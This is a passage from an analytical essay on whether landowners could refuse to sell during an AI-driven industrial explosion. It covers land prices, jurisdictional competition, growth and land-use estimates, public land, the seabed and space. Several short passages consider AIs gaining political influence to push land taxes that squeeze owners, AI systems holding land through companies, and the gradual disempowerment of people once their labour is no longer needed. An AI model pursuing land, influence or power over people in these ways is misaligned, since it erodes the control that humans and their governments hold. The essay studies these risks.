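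Land prices also depend on the returns investors can get elsewhere. Land that earns a constant rent of $100,000 a year is worth $2 million if other investments return 5 percent, but only $500,000 if they return 20 percent. At 20 percent, the land would be worth $2 million only if investors expected the rent to grow by 15 percent a year. A rapid expansion that made factories extremely profitable could therefore lower land prices until builders began to run short of land.

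### High prices and forced sales

Very valuable land can be hard for its owner to keep. Suppose the rancher earns $100,000 a year from cattle and a builder offers her $50 million. Invested at 5 percent, that would bring in $2.5 million a year, so keeping the valley costs her $2.4 million a year in lost income. Some owners will refuse anyway because the land is their home or they object to the factory. But as scarcity raises the price, more of them will sell to whoever can make the most money from the land, which in this scenario is likely to be an AI-run company.

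A rancher who leases out her land keeps the title and may earn a good income. But if industry doubled every year, a fifty-year lease would leave the tenant in control of the land through fifty doublings. If the lease fixed the rent in advance, the rancher would also miss most of the increase in the land's value.

Taxes could force her to act even if she wanted neither to sell nor to lease. A 1 percent annual tax on land worth $50 million is $500,000, five times what she earns from cattle. She would have to find another source of money, lease the land, or sell it. Many American states protect farmers from this by taxing farmland on its value for farming, but legislatures can change those rules. If AIs gained political influence, they might favour high land taxes because people living on valuable sites would struggle to pay them. AI landowners would owe the tax too, and the fear of setting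 a precedent, which Assadi relies on, might deter some of them from supporting it. But a general tax looks much less like theft than singling out a group of owners, and an AI that used its land productively could afford to pay it. The tax would achieve some of what a forced sale by the state achieves, without anyone taking the title.

### Receiving income and controlling the asset

If people did sell their land and live on the proceeds, they would depend on others to keep paying them. Trammell and his colleague Anson Ho examine this problem in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI and robots that could take over most human work. The essay compares proposals for sharing the gains after AGI by how much control each gives people over the assets that produce those gains.

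| Proposal | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from investments the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares or other assets | They vote as shareholders themselves |
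| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own equipment and buildings | They can quickly direct, shut down or even destroy them |

The order is approximate. A democratic state that voted all its shares together might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders could. Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly, but they include them to show the most extreme form of direct control over an asset.

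The argument for such control is that income from the state may not be secure once people's work loses its value. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed educated workers who lived in cities and could organise strikes. Robots would remove that bargaining power. With kill switches, people could once again stop production, by turning off machines instead of refusing to work.

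Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, especially the elderly, and they see no reason these payments would have to stop. People who received a basic income could also choose how much control they wanted by buying anything from bonds to voting shares to a family farm. But they might save too little, and the state might provide control more cheaply. Letting a few people own most of the machines could also give them too much political power, which would harm everyone else.

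The same distinction applies to the rancher's choices. If she sells the valley for bonds, she has an income but no say over what happens there. Shares in the factory company would give her a vote, though probably a very small one. A lease that let her evict the factory would come closest to a kill switch, but it would work only if courts ordered the eviction and the government let them.

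## The case that governments would change the law or stop enforcing it

The Utah rancher would need the state's help to evict a factory, and on the third view governments would withdraw that help once it obstructed growth they wanted. Legislators could widen eminent domain, limit compensation or exempt factories from zoning. Officials could also leave the law unchanged and ignore the rancher's requests to enforce it.

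Supporters of this view make two arguments. The first is that competition between governments for industry and military power could push even a government that answers to its voters to override landowners. The second is that governments protect people because they need people's taxes and military service, and full automation would end that need even in a country with no rivals.

### Competition between jurisdictions

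Binder expects regulation to slow an automated build-out, but he thinks stopping it would be very hard because builders could go almost anywhere. He reasons about countries as he does about American states. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both gave them up, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing them. Binder writes that "someone would say yes", because breaking ranks would make a country far richer within a few years and that temptation would never go away.

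Fear of attack could motivate governments as strongly as money. An automated economy could produce weapons without defence workers and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so even a country with few people could become a major military power. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. A government that saw a rival building at that speed might decide it could not wait for landowners who refused to sell to change their minds.

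The gap would stay at four to one if both countries kept doubling every year. It would widen if larger economies grew faster, which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes as likely once AI can replace all human labour. The essay uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another and they do not trade. By the time the smaller economy has grown by a third, the larger one has doubled and is three times its size. When the smaller one has grown by two-thirds, the larger one is six times its size.

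But countries trade and copy each other, and Forethought tentatively expects this to let latecomers keep up unless the leader makes a large, well-coordinated effort to stop them. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, because Germany already has workers and factories that AI systems could direct. Germany would then build its own robots. A country that took a few years to settle terms with its landowners might therefore be able to catch up, so its government would be under less urgent pressure to override them. Copying would also give builders more countries to choose from, but it wouldn't help a country that refused the expansion permanently.

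### The car plant at Singur

An Indian dispute shows how easily a builder can leave and how much a government can lose by siding with it. In 2006 the state of West Bengal took about 1,000 acres of farmland at Singur so that Tata Motors could build a plant for the Nano, a very cheap car. The state used a colonial-era law that did not require the owners' consent. Many farmers accepted compensation, but others refused it and joined protests led by the opposition politician Mamata Banerjee. Tata abandoned the nearly finished plant in October 2008. Within days it agreed to move to Gujarat, on the other side of the country, where the new factory opened in June 2010.

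This is what we would expect if Binder is right. West Bengal lost the factory to another state, and the protests delayed Tata by less than two years. But the left-wing coalition that took the land for the project lost the 2011 state election to Banerjee, after 34 years in power. In 2016 India's Supreme Court cancelled the acquisition, partly because officials had not properly considered the farmers' objections. It ordered the state to return the land and let the farmers keep any compensation they had received.

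Gujarat won the plant without taking anyone's farm, because it offered Tata land that the state already owned. Competition between governments puts little pressure on private landowners while some governments have empty public land to offer. The pressure would grow if builders used up the public land.

The court's ruling also came ten years after the state took the fields. That was soon enough to help the farmers because Tata had already left. But if a robot factory had stood there, and its industry had doubled in size every year, the industry would have grown about a thousandfold before the farmers won.

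### Whether autocracies industrialise faster

A government that does not face elections might have kept the plant at Singur by force. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2022), in *Regimes and industrialization*, tested whether autocracies industrialise more than democracies, using data on most of the world's countries over 200 years. They expected this for three reasons. Autocrats depend on small groups of supporters, such as generals and industrialists, and can reward them with tax breaks or cheap land while everyone else bears the cost. Autocrats also tend to have more to fear from wars and uprisings, which gives them a reason to want steel and railways. Finally, they can use force against people who get in the way, and seizing land for a factory is quicker and cheaper than buying it from thousands of small owners and fighting community groups in court.

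The 2020 working-paper version scores each country on how fair its elections were, who could vote, and how free people were to speak and organise. It adds up these scores over each country's history, giving slightly less weight to earlier years, because a power plant may run for decades after it is approved. It then compares each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of things that never change, such as geography. It also adjusts for worldwide trends and for differences in income and population.

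| Measure of industry | Years covered | Result of the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Goods carried by rail | 1852–1993 | Higher under autocracy |
| Energy consumption | 1816–2012 | Higher under autocracy, and the most consistent result |
| Iron and steel production | 1816–2012 | Higher under autocracy, but possibly by chance |
| Manufacturing's share of the economy | 1960–2017 | Higher under autocracy |

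The estimated differences are large. If one of two similar countries with long histories of harsh rule became about as democratic as Britain was in the 1950s, then fifteen years later the one that remained an autocracy would carry about 49 percent more freight by rail and get about 3 percentage points more of its GDP from manufacturing. The freight result is shaky, because it disappeared when Gerring and colleagues accounted for how much freight each country had carried earlier. The steel result became clearer when they averaged the figures over five or ten years. Leaving out the communist countries changed little.

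This is reasonable evidence that autocracies build more heavy industry, but it does not show that they do so by taking land, which the study did not measure. Gerring and colleagues cannot rule out cheap labour as the explanation, since autocracies often suppress unions and the study found that democracies pay higher wages. The explanation matters a lot here because low wages would be no advantage in an industry staffed by robots, while the power to seize land could become more valuable. More industry does not always mean more wealth, either. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, Chinese officials took people's pots and pans to melt down in backyard furnaces.

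Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian countries would have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. One of them might then build the most industry even if another country developed AGI first. China is the obvious candidate. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* Its government also has less private land ownership to overcome, because the state owns urban land and village collectives own rural land.

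Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* disagrees, arguing that industrial revolutions need strong demand and have happened only in advanced, democratic, capitalist economies, whereas China has weak demand and overcapacity. But Prussia, Meiji Japan and the Soviet Union all industrialised without being democracies. Weak consumer demand might also matter less in the economy Binder describes, which mostly makes machines and factories for its own expansion. Someone would still have to pay for those machines and factories, but a government could.

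China has recently been holding its own companies back, which is a more serious problem for the idea of an authoritarian advantage. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, gives several examples in *China's biggest weakness on AI* (The Korea Times, 2026). In April 2026 a Chinese court ruled that an AI firm could not legally dismiss an employee just because it had automated his job. Soon afterwards, regulators reportedly suspended new licences for self-driving vehicles across the country because of a mass robotaxi failure in Wuhan. Taxi drivers there had long asked the authorities to slow the technology down.

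Frey's explanation is that China spends only about 10 percent of GDP on social programmes, less than half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. People who lose their jobs have little to fall back on, so the government has more reason to fear their anger. Britain also sent soldiers against machine-breakers in 1812, but it had a system of poor relief unmatched in Europe, and Frey cites research finding fewer riots in the English counties that spent more per person on relief. If the same applies to land, governments that want it quickly might do better to pay owners generously than to send in the police.

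### Governments that no longer need their people

Frey's account assumes that an angry population can still hurt a government. Binder argues that full automation would remove much of people's power over their rulers. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, and he thinks this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that "Full automation could make every state a petrostate". If robot factories supplied most of Utah's revenue and drones did most of the fighting, officials who sided with a factory against a rancher would lose almost nothing.

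*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this reasoning beyond governments. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. As AI replaces that work, the incentive to serve people weakens, and votes and purchases have less effect. This could happen without anyone planning it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud compared people's position to that of monarchs, who once owned everything and had absolute power but ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act.

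Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which rivalry between countries and a desperate need for growth lead politicians to create a separate legal and regulatory regime for AI companies. These companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become part of the security state. Once production and military power no longer depend on the size of the population, the people in charge have a reason to undo reforms such as public education.

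Carvalho also mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who lost their place in society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. The state no longer needed the samurai and ended their privileges. In 1876 it forced them to exchange their hereditary stipends for bonds, which paid most of them much less. Some rebelled the next year, and the new conscript army put down the rebellion.

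Oil states are a broader test, because oil money has already made some governments less dependent on taxpayers. Researchers disagree about whether the money also makes them less accountable. Ross (2012), in *The Oil Curse*, argued that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, studied countries as far back as 1800 and found no such general tendency.

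The evidence on property is also mixed. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that between 1960 and 2006, governments were more likely to seize oil companies when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Norway had elections, independent courts and a working tax system long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and private property has remained secure there. Kuwait was far less democratic, but in the 1950s and 1960s its government bought land from citizens at inflated prices to share out oil money, though the ruling family and rich merchants gained the most.

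Binder's comparison therefore works better for badly governed states than for oil states in general. But even Norway is a weak test of his argument, because its government still taxes workers and needs them to run the rest of the economy. Oil wells also take up little ground, so rulers who depend on oil revenue have had little reason to take farmland. An AI-directed expansion could make the land itself valuable, and the seizures of oil companies suggest that a government with weak institutions would be most tempted to take it then.

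### Whether governments could resist the pressure

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments gain less from loosening their rules than they think. The belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race makes sense only if a lead lasts and if rules cause serious delays, and he disputes both. On one popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Governments can also speed up regulation without abolishing it. After Congress began modernising drug approval in 1992, the median review time for new drugs eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing American banking reforms that cost the industry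 more than $50 billion a year.

He is writing about AI safety rules, and his point about short-lived leads applies less well to factories. A rival can copy software almost for free, but a rival that copies a factory's design still has to build the factory. His evidence on delay is more useful for land. A county that decided every application within three months, using published standards, could keep its power to refuse without delaying builders much. But this would not satisfy a government that objected to the refusals themselves.

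Governments could also agree on common limits, so that none of them lost industry by protecting its landowners. Abiri's account of AI diplomacy is discouraging, since the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and other countries signed in 2023, is to meet again. Antarctica is a more hopeful case, because the countries that govern it by treaty agreed in 1991 to ban mining there, and the ban is still in force. However, no company was mining in Antarctica at the time, so nobody had to give up an existing income.

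A treaty on robot factories would demand much more of its members, but they could check compliance fairly easily, because mines and power plants are visible from space. It might not need every country to join. Forethought points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, and that a trading bloc of that size could outgrow everyone else. Such a bloc could probably adopt some common protection for landowners and still stay ahead. If its rules slowed it down too much, though, the countries outside would eventually overtake it.

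People could instead protect themselves by passing strong laws while governments still need their votes and taxes. The US Constitution, for example, has required compensation for taken property since 1791, and amending it normally takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But judges can weaken a right without an amendment or new legislation, as New York's highest court did with the landowners' rights in *Boomer*.

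In Alaska, a constitutional protection has held up better than a statutory one. The state gets much of its revenue from oil and has no personal income tax. In 1976 its voters amended the constitution to create a fund for some of the oil money and bar politicians from spending the principal. The yearly dividend that residents receive from the fund is protected only by ordinary law, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, while the principal remained protected. Landowners who wanted to keep a right to refuse would presumably be safer if that right were in the constitution rather than a statute, as long as the government still obeyed its courts.

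### Questions that divide the three positions

Supporters of the three positions disagree about five questions on which there is evidence.

- **How much land would the expansion need, and how soon?** If builders could fit their factories onto cheap or public land for many years, few owners would be able to demand much, and governments would have little reason to override them. If they ran short quickly, owners could charge more but would also face more pressure.
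- **Do refusals stand today?** Landowners and communities who regularly stop large projects would be evidence that property law can hold. If governments usually find a way around them, a richer and faster-growing industry could expect the same help.
- **Who controls the regulators?** A builder does not need to break the law if it can choose the people who write or apply it.
- **What happened to owners in past booms?** English enclosure and the rushes for gold, oil and other resources show what governments did when someone else could make much more money from a piece of land than the people already using it.
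- **Do companies need human owners?** If they do, some person will always have a legal claim on the factories. If they do not, an AI system could use a company to buy the rancher's valley and keep it indefinitely.

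## How much land the expansion would need, and when

How long builders could use only public land, as Tata did in Gujarat, depends on how fast the expansion grows and how much land each round of growth takes up. The main estimates of speed don't cover land, so the area needed has to be calculated separately.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining goes into aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The US government surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and the 2017 set that Binder uses covers 402 industries. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950,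 and his projection came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

An economy with only one product shows how the calculation works. Suppose machines worth $100 can make $120 worth of new machines a year without any workers. Of that output, $30 worth goes to parts and materials, and $20 worth replaces old machines that wear out. The remaining $70 worth adds to the stock, which grows at 70 percent a year and doubles in about a year if new machines start work at once. For an economy with hundreds of industries, John von Neumann worked out the mathematics for finding the mix in which all of them can grow together at the fastest rate they can sustain.

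Binder finds that an economy in which robots and computer chips did all the work could double its physical output about once a year. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. The doubling time is still well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build factories. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one.

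The start would be slower, because industry now makes few robots and not enough of the machine tools needed to build more. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. It lags behind other industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand.

Binder's model does not price land or permits. It counts equipment and structures as capital, and industries can always make more of both. Firms in the tables pay rent, but in the model they never run out of sites. One version also removes all regulatory delays, on the assumption that AI would eliminate them. Yet the notes to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, say the annual doubling would hold even under "heavy regulation".

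That could be roughly true of rules that only add time. Let k be the growth rate without delays and L the number of years each new machine waits before it can start work. The machines that start today come from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller, so the actual growth rate g satisfies g = k·e^(−gL). If the economy would otherwise double every year, k is 0.69, and the equation gives these results:

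| Wait for every new machine | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 4.6 years |

This is close to the worst case, because it assumes builders make the machines first and leave them idle until the permit arrives. Even with a ten-year wait for everything, the economy would grow faster than China's did at the height of its boom, when output took about seven years to double. But the equation doesn't account for refusals, which keep a builder off a site no matter how long the builder waits.

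In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a similar speed for robots. American manufacturers use about twice as much physical capital as they add in value each year, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. As a check, Davidson and Hadshar imagine a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does $240,000 worth of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, so they raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about one because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

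The two estimates are not independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. They also end their appendix less confidently, with initial doublings taking "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The land estimates below have the same limitation, since they show what would happen if growth continued at these rates.

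### How many doublings would fill the land

Electricity use is a reasonable guide to how much land the expansion would need, because every factory uses electricity and solar farms would probably take up more space than the factories. The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, or 500 gigawatts on average. Sunny ground receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Panels turn roughly a fifth of that into electricity, and the rows need gaps between them, so a solar farm delivers about 10 watts per square metre of its site.

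At that rate, solar farms could supply all of today's US electricity from 50,000 square kilometres, or about 12 million acres. This is about half a percent of the country's land, and less than half the area American farmers use to grow corn for ethanol. Supplying the world's electricity, about 3.6 terawatts on average, would take 360,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Germany.

If generating today's electricity takes an area a and builders can use an area A, the land fills up after log₂(A/a) doublings of electricity output. The table compares solar farms with nuclear plants, whose sites produce around 250 watts per square metre, excluding uranium mines. The first two rows start from US electricity and the last from the world's.

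| Land available | Area in square kilometres | Doublings with solar | Doublings with nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal land | 2.6 million | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| All US land | 9.15 million | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| The world's ice-free land | 130 million | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Solar farms would not cover every farm, city and mountain, but putting half the land off limits removes only one doubling. Replacing the fuel in cars, boilers and furnaces with electricity would remove another if it doubled the starting demand. However, a solar film that covered the ground without gaps and converted a quarter of the sunlight could deliver about 40 watts per square metre, which would add two doublings.

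Nuclear power would allow between four and five more doublings before land ran out, but heat would become a problem first. A reactor gives off about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, and the electricity also becomes heat when used. After eight doublings of the world's electricity, nuclear plants and the use of their power would add more than 5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Builders who chose nuclear power to save land would therefore face a severe climate problem at about the time solar builders ran out of land.

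Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots, which seems to leave much more room for growth. That is at least a billion times as many as have been built so far, or about thirty doublings. Most of the difference comes from the starting point, since the world has hardly any humanoid robots but already has a large electricity industry. They also assume that robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Ordinary solar farms would have to cover the planet twice over to produce that much power. Ice-free land could power about 13 trillion of their robots, but this is only three doublings fewer.

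### Why the shortage would come late

With solar farms, the United States would use about 2 percent of its land after two doublings, 9 percent after four, 35 percent after six, and 70 percent after seven. On Binder's figures, the first two doublings would take about six years. If each later doubling took one to two years, solar farms would cover an area equal to all federal land 10 to 13 years after full automation, all US land after roughly 12 to 17 years, and all the world's ice-free land after 13 to 19 years.

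Growth might also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before better technology doubles their growth rate. Suppose electricity followed the same pattern, starting with a one-year doubling time that halved after every three doublings. The world's ice-free land would then be full in about five years, and builders would take the last seven-eighths of it in under a year.

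The individual dates are not very reliable, because Binder expects technology to change a great deal within a few doublings, and new machines might need far less land or far more. Whatever the dates, if land use keeps pace with output, it goes from a tenth of the available land to all of it in a little over three doublings.

Land law would therefore be hardest to uphold late in the expansion. If the rancher in the Utah example refused in the first few years, the builder could choose another valley. Once most valleys were full, the builder would have few alternatives. By then AI systems would probably be far more capable than when the expansion began, and the government might rely on AI-run industry for most of its revenue. Successful refusals in the early years would be poor evidence that the right to refuse would survive.

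Owners and governments could see the shortage coming, though. Builders might buy or lease land years before they needed it, so some of the conflict would start earlier. Voters could also decide early which land to keep out of use, while doing so would cost the builders little.

### Sites that run short first

Total area overstates the supply of land for anything that needs more than flat ground. If only one acre in a hundred has the water, minerals or transport a project needs, builders run out of suitable land between six and seven doublings sooner than if they could use every acre. If solar farms in the United States could use only one acre in a hundred, they would run out of land during the first doubling.

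The expansion would need land that contains ore, and for some metals that land is concentrated in a few places. Most of the world's platinum-group metals come from three deposits, in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Mines would also need more land for each tonne of metal as the best deposits ran out. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent, and halving the grade means digging up twice as much rock for the same metal.

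Water, ports and grid connections are scarce for different reasons. A dry valley may have enough sunlight for a solar farm but no unclaimed water for a factory. A port needs deep water close to shore, and an existing power line has limited capacity. Builders can add grid connections, but they must again find a continuous strip of land for the line.

Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Builders could therefore afford to pay mine owners generously. Even if minerals cost ten times as much, they would account for only about a tenth of output. An owner who refused to sell at any price would be more of an obstacle, unless builders could switch materials. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, for example, but platinum-group metals are harder to replace in some uses.

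The first serious disputes would therefore probably be over a few valuable sites, while most land was still cheap. Their outcomes would show whether governments respected an owner's refusal when the builder could not easily go elsewhere. But the disputes would affect few owners, so a government could take those sites with compensation and leave everyone else's land alone.

### Public land and deserts

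The US government owns about 28 percent of the country, mostly in the West and Alaska. It owns nearly two-thirds of Utah and about four-fifths of Nevada. A builder that leased this land would need the federal government's consent, but would not have to persuade any private owner to sell. The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and Congress has assigned much of that property to agencies that can lease it or grant rights of way. Recent presidential orders on data-centre permits also direct agencies to offer federal sites.

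Much federal land is protected, remote or already in use. Congress has reserved national parks and wilderness areas, and more than a third of all federal land is in Alaska, far from most factories and power lines. Ranchers graze cattle on much of the rest. If the Utah rancher uses federal land next to her own, she does so under a permit that gives her no title. The government can cancel the permit to devote the land to another public purpose, so she could lose most of her pasture even if she refused to sell her valley. She would usually get two years' notice and payment for improvements such as fences.

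Large deserts elsewhere would provide more space, and governments own much of this land too. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, roughly as much as the United States. Solar farms covering all of it could generate enough power for the world's present electricity supply to double between four and five times. The builder would have to deal with about ten governments, some of which are at war or have little control over their deserts, and move the power, or products made with it, a long way.

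For a while, the officials who manage public land would have the most control over where the expansion went. They could demand rent, limit the area or refuse to lease at all. In a democracy, people who do not own land would have some influence over these decisions, because they elect the government that the officials answer to.

### The seabed

The ocean floor could relieve a shortage of minerals. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock that lie loose on the seabed. They contain more nickel and cobalt than all known reserves on land. Nobody lives in the zone or holds title to it, but companies still need permission to mine there.

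The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind", and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the industry. More than 40 governments supported a moratorium on deep-sea mining. The Authority still had no rules for commercial mining, and its council delayed them again that July, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

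The United States never joined the convention and issues licences under its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. A company needs an exploration licence and then a commercial recovery permit. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration for both. According to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), the company expected a decision by mid-December 2026. The agency had already certified the exploration application, and two conservation groups sued over this in September. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, accuses the agency of withholding documents that the public had a right to see in its statement *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

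An American permit may not settle who owns the nodules. Scholars disagree about whether a country outside the convention can give a miner good title to them. In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that either way, customary international law still requires the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining begins. Such law binds countries through their general practice. He adds that sediment clouds will drift across the boundaries of any licensed area.

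Two contractors, NORI and TOML, have also taken the Authority to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes their case as the first contentious proceedings before the seabed chamber of the international law-of-the-sea tribunal. Both firms are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, which is seeking an American permit while they fight the Authority over their rights under the international system.

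The United States does not need the Authority's permission to mine in its own waters. Tomesco (2026), in *US opens vast Pacific seabed to mining*, reported plans in August to auction leases near the Northern Mariana Islands. By 20 November the government had awarded its first deep-sea mining exploration leases. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported that one company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, an area about the size of Mississippi. That bid works out at about 19 cents an acre.

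Ten days later, a federal court halted the administration's Pacific mining plans. Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026) reported that regulators had broken the Endangered Species Act by failing to assess the risks to endangered marine life. The government wanted the mining and had sold the rights very cheaply, but it still could not override its own environmental law. The ruling may only delay the plans, because regulators could do the assessment and try again, or Congress could change the law.

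The surface of the high seas may be easier to use. The convention lets countries build artificial islands and other installations there if they take account of other countries' interests. Floating solar farms covering the whole ocean and generating 10 watts per square metre would add about two doublings to the total for land. Storms and the distance from shore would make this much more expensive than building in a desert.

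### Space

Builders in space would have no neighbours and no landowners to pay, but they also could not buy land. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body. Most lawyers read this as ruling out private ownership of land there too, since no government could grant title. The treaty also requires countries to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

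A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell resources they obtain from asteroids or the Moon, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. At least 60 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles led by the United States, which hold that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The 1979 Moon Agreement is more restrictive and calls for an international system to govern mining, but few countries have joined the agreement, and none of the three largest space powers has. As of late 2026, no treaty sets detailed rules for space mining, but a UN working group is due to recommend principles in 2027.

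A company could therefore own a factory on the Moon and the metal it produced, but not the site. The treaty requires countries to respect each other's activities, which gives the factory some protection from interference, but it does not set a distance that rivals must keep. If two companies wanted the same patch of ice near the Moon's south pole, neither could hold legal title to it.

Space is unlikely to help during the first few doublings, because launching heavy equipment is expensive and builders would still have plenty of land on Earth. It might become attractive as land ran short, when industry would be hundreds of times larger and better able to afford launches. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, enough for roughly 31 more doublings. But the first machines would have to be launched from Earth, which in the United States requires land and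 a federal licence.

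## When a landowner refuses to sell

As long as builders have plenty of land to choose from, refusals will cause the most trouble for projects that can't be built elsewhere, such as the power line in the Utah example. An owner who refuses to sell a parcel that a larger project needs, or who demands a large share of the project's gain, is called a hold-out.

### Why a line is easier to block than a factory

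Suppose a project needs every one of 100 parcels, and each owner has a 99 percent chance of agreeing to sell. If the owners decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Chance that each owner sells | Chance of getting all 100 parcels | Chance of getting all 300 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent |
| 99 percent | 37 percent | 5 percent |
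| 95 percent | 0.6 percent | About 1 in 5 million |

A factory builder is in a much better position. Even if only one owner in ten would sell, a builder with 50 suitable valleys to choose from has a 99.5 percent chance of finding a seller.

Hold-outs can also block a project when every owner would sell at a reasonable price. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of Guidacres, a tract divided among a thousand owners, each with one parcel that is worth $8,000 to them. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would together pay $10 million to turn the tract into a park, so a sale at $9 million would benefit everyone. But if just over half the owners insist on $12,000 each, the total price passes $10 million even if the rest accept $8,000, and the town gets no park. Each owner has a reason to try this, because the town can't finish the park without their parcel.

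The builder of a power line can sometimes go around a landowner who refuses to sell, which limits what the landowner can demand. If a line costs $3 million a mile and avoiding a ranch adds two miles, the builder should be willing to pay the rancher up to $6 million. She can demand more if she owns a mountain pass or the land next to a substation. Railways are harder to reroute than power lines because trains need gentle slopes and wide curves.

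### Buying in secret

Owners can't demand a share of a project they don't know about. In 1964 and 1965, Walt Disney's company bought about 27,000 acres near Orlando through companies with unrelated names, for an average of roughly $200 an acre. Nearby land prices jumped once a local newspaper identified the buyer.

A builder can also use options, contracts that give it the right to buy a parcel at a fixed price before a certain date. It could collect options along three different routes and buy land only on the first route for which it had every option. If each route crossed 100 parcels and each owner had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, trying three routes instead of one would raise the chance of securing a full route from 37 percent to about 75 percent. The routes usually meet at both ends, though, so the owners there could still block all three.

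In a 2006 article on the public-use requirement, the legal scholar Daniel Kelly argued that private developers seldom need eminent domain because they can buy land secretly, while governments have to plan in public. His argument works for a factory but not for most long power lines, since state regulators usually have to approve the route and the owners along it find out.

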